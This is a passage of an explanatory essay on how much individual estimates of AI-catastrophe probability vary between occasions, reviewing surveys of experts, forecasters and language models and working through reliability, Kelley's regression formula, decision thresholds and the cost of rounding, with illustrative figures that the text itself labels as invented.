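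Each session would end with the log. Each person would get the same questions in the same order every time, so that a change in the questionnaire can't be mistaken for a change of mind. Another 100 people would answer for the first time in the third session. If their average differs clearly from the regular participants' average, the earlier sessions have probably changed the regular participants' opinions.

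The organiser would begin with three comparisons, all in log-odds. The results below are invented.

| Comparison | Standard deviation of the difference | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of the AI question, same session | 0.80 | Noise that differs from answer to answer |
| The same control question, two sessions | 0.99 | All occasion noise |
| The same AI question, two sessions | 1.41 | All occasion noise and real changes of mind |

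Dividing the second figure, 0.99, by √2 gives occasion noise of 0.7 for a single answer, a variance of 0.49. The first figure gives a variance of 0.32 for the noise within a session. The remaining 0.17 comes from moods and other influences that affect a whole session. To estimate real changes of mind, the organiser subtracts 0.99² from 1.41² and gets a variance of about 1, so members' considered judgments typically moved by about 1 in log-odds between sessions. With 200 people, sampling error would leave this last figure between about 0.8 and 1.2.

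Heise's formula gives a second estimate of the noise that doesn't depend on the control questions. If it is also about 0.7, the organiser can be fairly confident in both estimates. If it is much higher, the AI question may be noisier than the controls, or some members may have had scares that passed before the third session. The log can help her tell which, because scares should be concentrated among people who reported alarming news.

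She could then use the noise estimate to set the smallest detectable change for individual members, and report how many members exceeded it alongside the 5% expected from noise alone. The excess-movement test would come last, after the twenty forecasts have resolved. It can identify people who keep revising their forecasts without becoming more certain, and the organiser can check whether the same people also moved most on AI, though the test can't show what happened on the AI question itself.

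The subtraction gives a negative number if answers to the control questions changed more than answers about AI. A variance can't be negative, so a result clearly below zero would mean that the control questions were noisier than the AI question, or that many members had remembered and repeated their answers about AI.

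## Repeated estimates of AI catastrophe

No published study appears to have reported how well people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe agree when they give them twice within days or weeks, without being given new information in between. So nobody knows how large occasion noise is in these estimates. In several studies, the same people answered more than once, or similar people answered some years apart, but in each study something besides noise could have changed the answers.

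### Before and after a talk

The shortest gap between two answers was about an hour, at a public talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, audience members chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

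In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Of these people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher range the second time, and 6 chose a lower one.

Soares wanted to persuade his audience, so most of the increases probably reflect the event, whether through a real change of mind or social pressure. The decreases are better evidence of noise. If noise is as likely to lower an answer as to raise it, and the event lowered nobody's estimate, then all 6 decreases and about 6 of the 29 increases were noise, or about 12 noisy changes among 89 people. This estimate is rough, because the talk probably cancelled some noisy decreases and Kestin's counterarguments may have caused some genuine decreases. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates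 and none raised them.

People who already knew the arguments had less to learn from the evening. Of the 42 who reported a great deal of prior exposure or expert knowledge, 32 (76%) stayed in the same range. If none of them had remembered their first answer or changed their mind, about 30% to 50% would have stayed in the same range with noise of 0.7 in log-odds, as in the invented panel, and about 50% to 70% with the students' noise of 0.38. These estimates vary with the width of the range and exclude the open-ended ranges at the top and bottom.

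These people seem more consistent than either figure predicts, but that may be because it is easy to remember which of seven options one chose an hour earlier. If 60% of them repeated a remembered choice and the rest answered afresh with noise of 0.7, about three quarters of the whole group would have chosen the same option both times.

### Three rounds with experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has a design much closer to a proper retest. It surveyed 272 AI experts in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about on a list of 24, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The worst level was catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

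But this was a Delphi study, which encourages experts to revise their answers between rounds. After each round, the researchers showed participants how the whole panel had answered and why. An expert who moved from 5% to 15% may have learned something from the reasons given, or may simply have moved closer to the rest of the panel.

The survey also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save them work, so an expert who skipped past a question looks perfectly consistent. If experts left 80% of their answers as they were, the rounds would correlate at 0.90 even if the answers they reconsidered had a reliability of 0.50.

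The study's data are public. If the files keep the rounds separate, anyone could count how many experts revised their estimates and how many moved closer to the panel's average. The data can't be used to calculate occasion noise, because the answers were pre-filled and nobody had to produce a fresh one. Heise's method, which uses three rounds, doesn't solve this problem because it assumes independent errors, and pre-filled answers violate that assumption.

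In the report, the panel gave a 21.5% probability of catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities" (AI systems able to deceive people or design weapons, for example), with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes how much the average might differ with another sample of experts. It doesn't measure how much one expert's answers would vary from month to month, which could be far more or far less.

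### Respondents without a memory

Memory interferes with every human retest, but researchers can ask a language model the same question repeatedly without showing it its earlier answers. This is about as close as researchers can get to the thought experiment in which Mr. Brown's brain is washed each time he answers a question, before he is asked it again. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers, five times each, and used the mean of each model's answers.

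With five runs from each of 241 models, an analyst could measure the variation between runs quite precisely and calculate a reliability across models without having to account for memory or news. But the result wouldn't measure how noisy people are, because the variation between a model's runs comes mainly from the random choice of words when it generates text. The paper also warns that the models' answers aren't independent judgments and probably repeat their training data, including published polls of experts. A model trained on those polls could give 10% every time without adding any evidence about the risk.

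### The same researchers three years later

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 352 respondents again in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. The team believed it was the first to follow up a group of AI forecasters in this way.

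The 49 people answered the question in the same format both times, so a change of format can't explain any difference. As a group, they first gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2062, and three years later the date was 2076. The change was not statistically significant, but with only 49 people that is weak evidence of stability. Individual answers could also change without changing the group's date, for example if half of the members moved theirs a decade earlier and the other half a decade later.

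The correlation between people's first and second forecasts would give some idea of how steady individuals were, but it would be imprecise with only 49 people. A correlation of 0.60, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.75. The correlation would also reflect both occasion noise and anything people learned in the three years between forecasts, such as that AI programs had beaten top professionals at poker.

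Besides these timing forecasts, both surveys asked for the probability that the long-run effect of such machines on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In 2019 the median answer was 2%. Some members of the follow-up group also answered this question, and Zhang and colleagues combined their answers with those of newly recruited researchers. If enough of the 49 answered it in both years, matching their answers would come closest to a retest of catastrophe estimates among AI researchers, though the two answers would be more than three years apart.

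Opinions about timing shifted quickly between two later surveys by AI Impacts, the project behind the 2016 survey. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. But the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% in both years when the question was worded the same way.

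The steady median of 5% is little evidence of whether individual researchers changed their estimates. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents and recruited from six publication venues instead of two, so most of the people were different. Many people also answer such questions with a round number like 5%, so the median can stay there even if a fair number of people change their minds.

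### Three wordings for three groups

The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked each participant for only one of three probabilities. The first was the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second was the probability that this happens because humans are unable to control advanced AI systems. The third was the same as the first but limited to the next 100 years.

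In the 2022 survey, the median probability was 10% for extinction from losing control of AI and 5% for extinction from AI in general. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. But different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves.

One possible explanation is that mentioning a loss of control raises people's estimates by bringing a vivid danger to mind. Another is chance. Suppose that half of all researchers would answer 5% or less, nearly everyone else would answer 10% or more, and each version goes to a hypothetical 150 people. The share answering 5% or less would then vary between groups with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Even if the wording makes no difference, one group could have 54% of such answers and a median of 5%, while another has 46% and a median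 of 10%.

Random assignment has the advantage that learning can't explain a difference between the groups, and neither can a difference in the kind of people who responded, beyond the luck of the draw. It is therefore a good way to measure the average effect of a wording, but it provides no information about occasion noise. For that, a researcher would have to give the same people both versions. One person's two answers would then differ for three reasons:

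difference = average effect of the wording + this person's own reaction to the wording + occasion noise

Averaging over people isolates the first term. The variation around the average contains the other two, and separating them would require asking the same people at least one version twice.

The wording of a question can have a large effect on the answer. Grace's survey and the follow-up both asked some people how likely human-level machines were within a given number of years, and asked others how many years it would take for the probability to reach a given level. The second format produced earlier dates. Zhang and colleagues describe the times as 57% shorter, but their regression coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to a reduction of about 43%. A person whose answer in the first format implied 50 years would say about 28 in the second. The result would not be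 statistically significant after their correction for multiple comparisons, but it is more credible because the 2016 survey had found the same effect.

The definition of catastrophe matters even more. In the May and June 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population by the same date, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Someone who has the smaller kind of disaster in mind one month and the larger kind the next may change her answer greatly without changing her opinion of AI, unless the question defines catastrophe precisely and she reads the definition.

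To catch misunderstandings before its surveys went out, AI Impacts had people take drafts while describing aloud what they thought the questions meant, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. This should reduce noise from misreading, but it can't remove a bias that the question produces in everyone who understands it correctly. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes this kind of objection to the framing of the extinction question. Even if the objection is right, a retest with the same question wouldn't detect the bias.

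### Ranges, percentages and "1 in X"

The Harvard audience answered a version of the general extinction question, and their median before the talk was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares attribute the difference partly to who came to the event, since people who attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unlikely to be typical. They had also added a line asking people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. The researchers could type any number, while the audience had to choose a range.

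A list of ranges can affect answers because people may take the middle of the list as normal. On the Harvard list, the middle range was 40% to 60%. People given a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90% might take a lower range as normal.

Ranges also hide some large changes while revealing small ones. An audience member who moved from 0.01% to 4% would have stayed in the bottom range despite a rise of 6 in log-odds, while one who moved from 39% to 41% would have changed ranges with a rise of only 0.08. The Harvard survey was therefore nearly useless for measuring noise in very low estimates, where researchers know least about noise.

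Typed percentages avoid this problem, but rounding causes a similar one. Someone who believes the risk is 0.08% but answers in whole numbers has to write 0% or 1%, and 1% would overstate her log-odds by about 2.5. If she were asked for odds of "1 in X" instead, she could write 1 in 1,000 and be off by only 0.2. But this format makes it easy to add or drop a zero, which changes the answer by a factor of ten.

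Asking for a percentage and asking for a "1 in X" estimate probably produce different averages and different amounts of noise. Researchers can compare the averages by giving each format to a random half of the respondents, but to compare the noise they have to ask everyone again in the same format. If they switched formats the second time, they couldn't tell whether an answer changed because the person's opinion was unsteady or because the format was different. In either format, an average of the raw probabilities would depend heavily on the few people who gave high answers, because noise can move an answer near zero much further up than down.

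### A panel with changing questions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could be used to study noise only if the same question appeared in at least two waves and each respondent's answers could be linked between them. The panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public, had run nine waves by June 2026, but they cover different subjects. The ninth covered catastrophes, and the waves shortly before it covered robotics, the economic effects of AI, security and geopolitics, AI research and development, and timelines.

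Even then, news would be a problem, and it can arrive during a single wave. The eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026, and asked, among other things, when an AI system would complete long software tasks on a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR added a new model to that benchmark on May 8, while the survey was still open. Two people who gave different answers in that wave may therefore have had different information. An analyst who had the exact time of each answer could compare those who responded before and after May 8. If the two groups were otherwise alike, a difference between their averages would measure the effect of the news.

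Respondents in the ninth wave gave separate probabilities of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress, which may reduce noise. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who answers a general question about AI catastrophe has to weigh such possibilities herself, and she may weigh them differently on different days.

Suppose her answers match those medians and she considers no other scenarios. If she gives rapid progress a 25% chance one day, her overall estimate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4%. If she gives it a 75% chance another day, her estimate is 8%, even though her opinion of how dangerous each kind of AI would be hasn't changed. Asking about the scenarios separately removes this source of variation, as long as the descriptions are specific enough. In the Delphi study, one scenario assumed that governments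 and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies, and the same expert could also imagine different policies in different months.

The panel members also gave the probability of a catastrophe from any cause, which allows a simple check for error within one sitting. Under rapid progress, the median was 10% for AI and 15% for all causes. Anyone who gave a higher figure for AI than for all causes made a mistake, and an analyst with the individual answers could count how often this happened. The count would give a minimum estimate of the noise, since most noisy answers don't produce a contradiction.

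### Sceptics who stay sceptical

Other studies have deliberately tried to change forecasters' minds. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast existential and catastrophic risks. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a four-stage deliberative process. One person's early and late forecasts in such a tournament can differ because of noise, but also because of months of hearing other people's arguments and any news that appeared in the meantime.

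The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together sceptics and people concerned about AI risk for an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out why. They looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither group moved substantially towards the other. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by roughly 20 percentage points, and the institute expected one of the best short-term cruxes to narrow that gap by only about 1 point.

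This persistence is good evidence that the two groups' disagreement isn't occasion noise. If a researcher sorted people into sceptics and worriers using first answers with a reliability of only 0.50, the log-odds gap between the groups would shrink by about half when they answered again, even if nobody had learned anything. A gap that hardly shrinks after long discussion suggests a much higher reliability.

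The size of the gap supports the same conclusion. Suppose half of a group are sceptics whose considered judgments are all 1%, and the other half are worriers whose considered judgments are all 21%. These figures are invented, apart from the 20-point gap. The two camps are 3.27 apart in log-odds, so the variance of considered judgments is (3.27/2)² = 2.67. With the invented panel's noise of 0.7, the reliability is 2.67 / (2.67 + 0.7²) = 0.85. A sceptic's single answer would exceed a worrier's only about once in 2,000 times.

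Within each camp, however, the reliability in this example is zero. With one answer from each person, a researcher could confidently tell the camps apart but could not tell which sceptic is the most sceptical.

Surveys of AI researchers suggest an even wider spread of opinion. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter said 25% or more. If answers were normally distributed in log-odds, those quartiles would imply a standard deviation of about 2.6. The table shows the resulting reliability for different amounts of noise.

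| Noise in log-odds | Where two thirds of answers fall, for someone at 10% | Reliability across people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 (students) | 7% to 14% | 0.98 |
| 0.7 (invented panel) | 5% to 18% | 0.93 |
| 1.4 | 3% to 31% | 0.71 |
| 1.83 | 2% to 41% | 0.50 |

The distribution is not normal, because on this scale the lower quartile is about twice as far from the median as the upper quartile. Even so, noise would have to be very large to reduce the reliability to 0.50. If someone eventually retests AI researchers, a correlation of 0.9 would not be surprising, and even then the same researcher could say 5% in one month and 18% in another.

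The institute's sceptics and worriers had an extra reason to be consistent. They joined the study as representatives of one side and defended it for weeks, so they may have repeated their original numbers partly because they were committed to that side. This would make their answers look more reliable than they are.

A persistent gap between the two groups does not show that either is right, because people can give the same estimate repeatedly whether or not it is accurate. A sceptic may always give a low number because she has seen many predictions of disaster fail, and a worrier may always give a high one because he found a particular argument convincing years ago. What people have read probably matters too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the central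 concepts of AI safety. This might lead them to underestimate the risk, or people who already expect a catastrophe might be more likely to study the subject. Either explanation would produce the same stable difference.

The gap between the institute's two groups also depends on the question. When the institute asked whether AI would have severe negative effects within the next thousand years, including extinction, major population declines and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. If every forecaster had given their group's median, the groups would be only 0.44 apart in log-odds, and noise of 0.7 would lower the reliability from 0.85 to 0.09. The larger the real differences within each group, the more they would raise that figure.

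## Acting on a noisy estimate

Suppose an official has to decide whether to pay for a safety measure, with only one adviser's estimate that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 30%. He knows she might have said 20% or 40% on another day. He first has to work out what she probably thinks, and then decide whether the noise in her estimate should affect his decision.

### Kelley's formula

In 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley faced the same problem with school tests. A pupil who scores far above the class average is probably good, but has probably also been lucky that day. Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, gave a formula for the best estimate of the pupil's true score, which for probability judgments becomes

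best guess of considered judgment = group mean + R × (report − group mean)

where R is the reliability across people in the group. R appears because the slope of the line that best predicts T from X is cov(T,X)/σ_X². If the noise is unrelated to T, this equals σ_T²/σ_X², which is the reliability. In Kelley's example, a girl scores 90 on a reading test in a grade with a mean of 66. The test's reliability was 0.75, so the best estimate of her true score is 84.

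Suppose the invented panel now centres on 5% and its reliability is still 0.82. In log-odds, 5% is −2.94 and a report of 30% is −0.85, so the best guess is −2.94 + 0.82 × 2.10 = −1.22, or about 23%. The official's uncertainty around that guess has a standard deviation of 0.63 in log-odds, so he can be 95% confident only that her considered judgment lies between about 8% and 51%.

If her considered judgment really is 30% and the official applies the correction formula to her answers on many occasions, his guesses will centre on 23%. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, points out that such estimates are biased for individuals in this way, although their errors are smaller on average across the group. For the panel, the typical error falls only from 0.70 to 0.63.

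### Which group she belongs to

Wainer (2000), in *Kelley's Paradox*, describes the formula as moving a score towards the mean of the examinee's group. But people belong to many groups, and Brennan notes that an examinee has an estimated true score for each. The table shows what the official would conclude from the same report of 30% if he placed his adviser in each of three invented groups, all with occasion noise of 0.7.

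| Group | Centre | Spread of considered judgments (log-odds) | Reliability | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole panel | 5% | 1.5 | 0.82 | 23% |
| Known sceptics | 1% | 0.75 | 0.53 | 7% |
| Known worriers | 25% | 0.75 | 0.53 | 28% |

An official should choose the group before hearing the number, because choosing it afterwards lets him get almost any answer he likes. He should also check that the number is plausible for that group. A member of the sceptics' group would report 30% or higher fewer than once in 5,000 times, so an official who hears 30% has more reason to doubt that the person who gave it is a typical sceptic than to believe that she really thinks 7%.

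The formula helps the official estimate his adviser's usual answer, but it doesn't correct any error in that answer. He moves from 30% to 23% because she probably gave a higher number than she usually would, and he would do so even if he thought the rest of the group knew nothing about AI. If he thinks they do know something, he may have reason to move further towards their average, but that is a separate adjustment that would apply even if her answers were perfectly reliable.

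### Acting above a threshold

Suppose the catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a measure that costs 50 would certainly prevent it. The official should act if the probability of the catastrophe exceeds 5%, because the probability times 1,000 is then more than 50.

His adviser's considered judgment is 4%, which is 0.23 below the 5% threshold in log-odds. Her occasion noise has a standard deviation of 0.7, so her answer will be above the threshold whenever the noise raises it by more than a third of a standard deviation. If the official simply follows her number, he will spend the money about 37% of the time, although she would advise against it on reflection.

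Kelley's formula doesn't change his decision if her group also centres on 5%, because it then moves reports towards the threshold but never across it. If her group centred on 1%, with the same spread as the panel, he should act only on a report above 7%. If it centred on 10%, a report of 4.3% would be enough for him to act.

Kelley worked through a similar case, in which a pupil scores 70 and the cut-off for the upper group is 60. With a standard error of 7.7, the pupil has about a 90% chance of belonging in the upper group. Kelley thought most tests of his day were too unreliable for firm decisions about individuals, and recommended placing pupils tentatively and making it easy to move them later.

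### What a wrong choice costs

Although the error rate is 37%, each error does little harm. If the probability is 4%, the measure prevents an expected loss of 40 units and costs 50, so paying for it wastes 10. The expected regret, meaning the average loss compared with the better choice, is 0.37 × 10, or about 3.7 units.

The table repeats the calculation for other considered judgments. It treats each considered judgment as the correct probability, so it measures only the damage done by noise.

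| Considered judgment | Chance of wrong choice (noise 0.7) | Cost of wrong choice | Expected regret (noise 0.7) | Expected regret (noise 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 40 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 2% | 9% | 30 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| 4% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 14% | 50 | 7.1 | 14.8 |
| 20% | 1.3% | 150 | 2.0 | 19.9 |

Noise often changes the decision when someone's considered judgment is close to the threshold, but the two options are then almost equally good. Noise of 0.7 rarely causes a wrong choice when the judgment is far from the threshold, though the wrong option would be much worse than the right one. Regret is largest between these extremes, at about 7 units for someone whose considered judgment is near 10%.

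This is reassuring up to a point. Regret of 3.7 units is 0.37% of the loss at stake, or $3.7 billion if the loss is a trillion dollars. The calculation also leaves out the harm done by changing course. An official who asks the 4% adviser every year and follows her answer will reverse the previous year's decision 47% of the time, which could ruin a research programme that takes years to build.

Noise may also matter much less than the error in the adviser's considered judgment. Suppose that judgment is 4% but the correct probability is 30%. If she had no occasion noise, the official would never act, and his expected regret would be 250 units. Her noise makes him act 37% of the time, which reduces his expected regret to 158 units, so making her more consistent would make the decision worse.

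### When noise changes the decision

Doubling the noise to 1.4 does little harm at 4%, where the official's choice was already nearly random. At 20%, where acting is clearly right, it raises the expected regret from 2 units to almost 20, because he now fails to act 13% of the time. Nobody has measured the noise in estimates of AI catastrophe, so he can't assume that his adviser's estimates have the lower noise level.

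Relying on one answer from one adviser also leaves no other answers to average out the noise. If her considered judgment is 10% and her errors are independent, asking her twice on separate occasions and averaging the answers in log-odds reduces the expected regret from 7.1 to 3.3 units, and asking four times reduces it to 0.8. Asking again takes very little effort compared with a measure that costs 50 units. Asking other people as well would usually help more.

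Acting on the highest of several reports is much worse, because it selects for noise. Suppose ten advisers all have a considered judgment of 2%, and the official acts if any of them reports more than 5%. Each adviser has a 9% chance of doing so, but the chance that at least one does is 60%. The expected regret rises from 2.6 units with one adviser to 18 with ten. If the official averaged their log-odds instead, the result would almost never exceed 5%.

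People have a sensible reason for using such rules, since one adviser may have noticed a danger that the others missed. The official can keep this benefit by treating a high report as a reason to ask the adviser for her argument and, some weeks later, for a new estimate. If he acts only when the highest of the ten reports is above 5% and the same adviser's new estimate is also above 5%, the chance of a false alarm falls from 60% to about 5%.

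### Whether rounding loses anything

An estimate of 10.5% may seem pretentious if the person giving it could as easily have said 8% or 13%. US intelligence agencies have long preferred words such as "unlikely", partly because they feared that exact numbers would suggest more rigour than their judgments had.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether the exact numbers in forecasts contain useful information. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions in the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015. They divided the probability scale into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and calculated how much the Brier score worsened on each question. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge that", three to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to lists of words such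 as "very unlikely". One seven-bin version followed the official 2015 list, which has narrower bins near 0% and 100%.

The table shows the mean increase in the Brier score, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasters | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Seven official bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained individuals | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
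| Superforecasters | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

The superforecasters' figures look very large partly because their scores were already so good. If a forecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, her Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two bins, raises the score to 0.0625, an increase of more than 15,000%. A few questions like this have a large effect on a mean, so the medians better show the usual loss.

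These losses are compatible with a good deal of occasion noise, because rounding adds another error without removing the noise. If a forecaster is well calibrated, rounding worsens her expected Brier score by the average squared distance it moves her forecasts. With seven equal bins and forecasts spread evenly within them, this is (1/7)²/12, or 0.0017, about a third of the effect of 7 points of noise. With two bins it is 0.021, or four times the effect of that noise. Rounding can improve the scores of overconfident forecasters by making their answers less extreme, but only crudely.

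Making fine distinctions doesn't seem to require unusual mathematical talent. Forecasters randomly assigned an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning could usefully divide the probability scale into more bins, as could those who worked in teams. Education, numeracy and cognitive style predicted almost nothing once Friedman and colleagues accounted for forecasting skill.

### Small probabilities decades away

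It is less clear whether these results extend to AI catastrophe. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues found about the same losses at shorter and longer horizons within their data, but they say the data can't show whether this holds for forecasts several years ahead.

The evidence that rounding reduces accuracy is also weaker for low probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues looked only at forecasts below about 14% and rounded them to the middle of that bin, the mean Brier score for all forecasters worsened by 3.4%, but the median improved by 0.5%. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved the mean by 1.1% and the median by 7.5%. Rounding probably helped here because many people said 0% or close to it about events that sometimes happened, and it raised their answers to 7%. Superforecasters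 still lost accuracy on these forecasts, by a median of 32% on the Brier score.

Rounding can also be expensive even where it barely affects the Brier score. If the correct probability is 1% and the adviser's answer is rounded to 7%, the expected score worsens by only 0.0036, but the official with a 5% threshold will pay for the measure and waste 40 units each time.

Scoring rules can also affect how hard forecasters try. A chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers an expert who must predict whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow and can pay to flip it as often as she likes today. Scoring rules that all reward honesty can give her very different incentives to keep flipping, so some lead to more precise forecasts than others. The Brier score hardly distinguishes 0.1% from 1%, so a tournament forecaster had little reason to work out which was right.

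The rounding study gives good grounds for keeping the difference between 10% and 20%, but provides little evidence about the difference between 0.1% and 0.3%. With noise of 0.7 in log-odds, someone whose considered judgment is 2% will give a higher number than someone at 1% about three times in four. Someone at 1.1% will do so only 54% of the time. The official therefore learns almost nothing from the extra digit when he compares two answers, but he gains nothing by deleting it.

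### A range or an exact number

A range can show how much an answer might change. An adviser who says "10%, though on another day I might say anything from 5% to 18%" makes it harder for the official to read too much into a change to 15% next year. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) makes a related argument about weather forecasts. When a forecaster is unsure which probability to assign, a single figure can mislead people who use it to limit their losses, so the paper suggests issuing betting odds instead. Someone who would bet on an event only if the price implied a probability of 2% or less, and against it only if the price implied 15% or more, is in effect giving a range of 2% to 15%.

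But a range on its own can leave the official unable to decide. Suppose his adviser says only "1% to 20%". The midpoint is 10.5% in percentages and 4.8% in log-odds, so whether he acts depends on which midpoint he uses. Words have the same problem. Friedman and colleagues recount that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were favourable.

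The official can also round an exact 4% to "about 5%", but he can't recover 4% from a report that says "unlikely". He needs the original numbers to average several answers or to measure how noisy they are.

The argument for ranges therefore mostly supports giving a range alongside the exact number. The adviser has to say what her range describes, because ranges for her own day-to-day variation, the disagreement among experts and her doubts about her whole way of thinking about AI can have very different widths.
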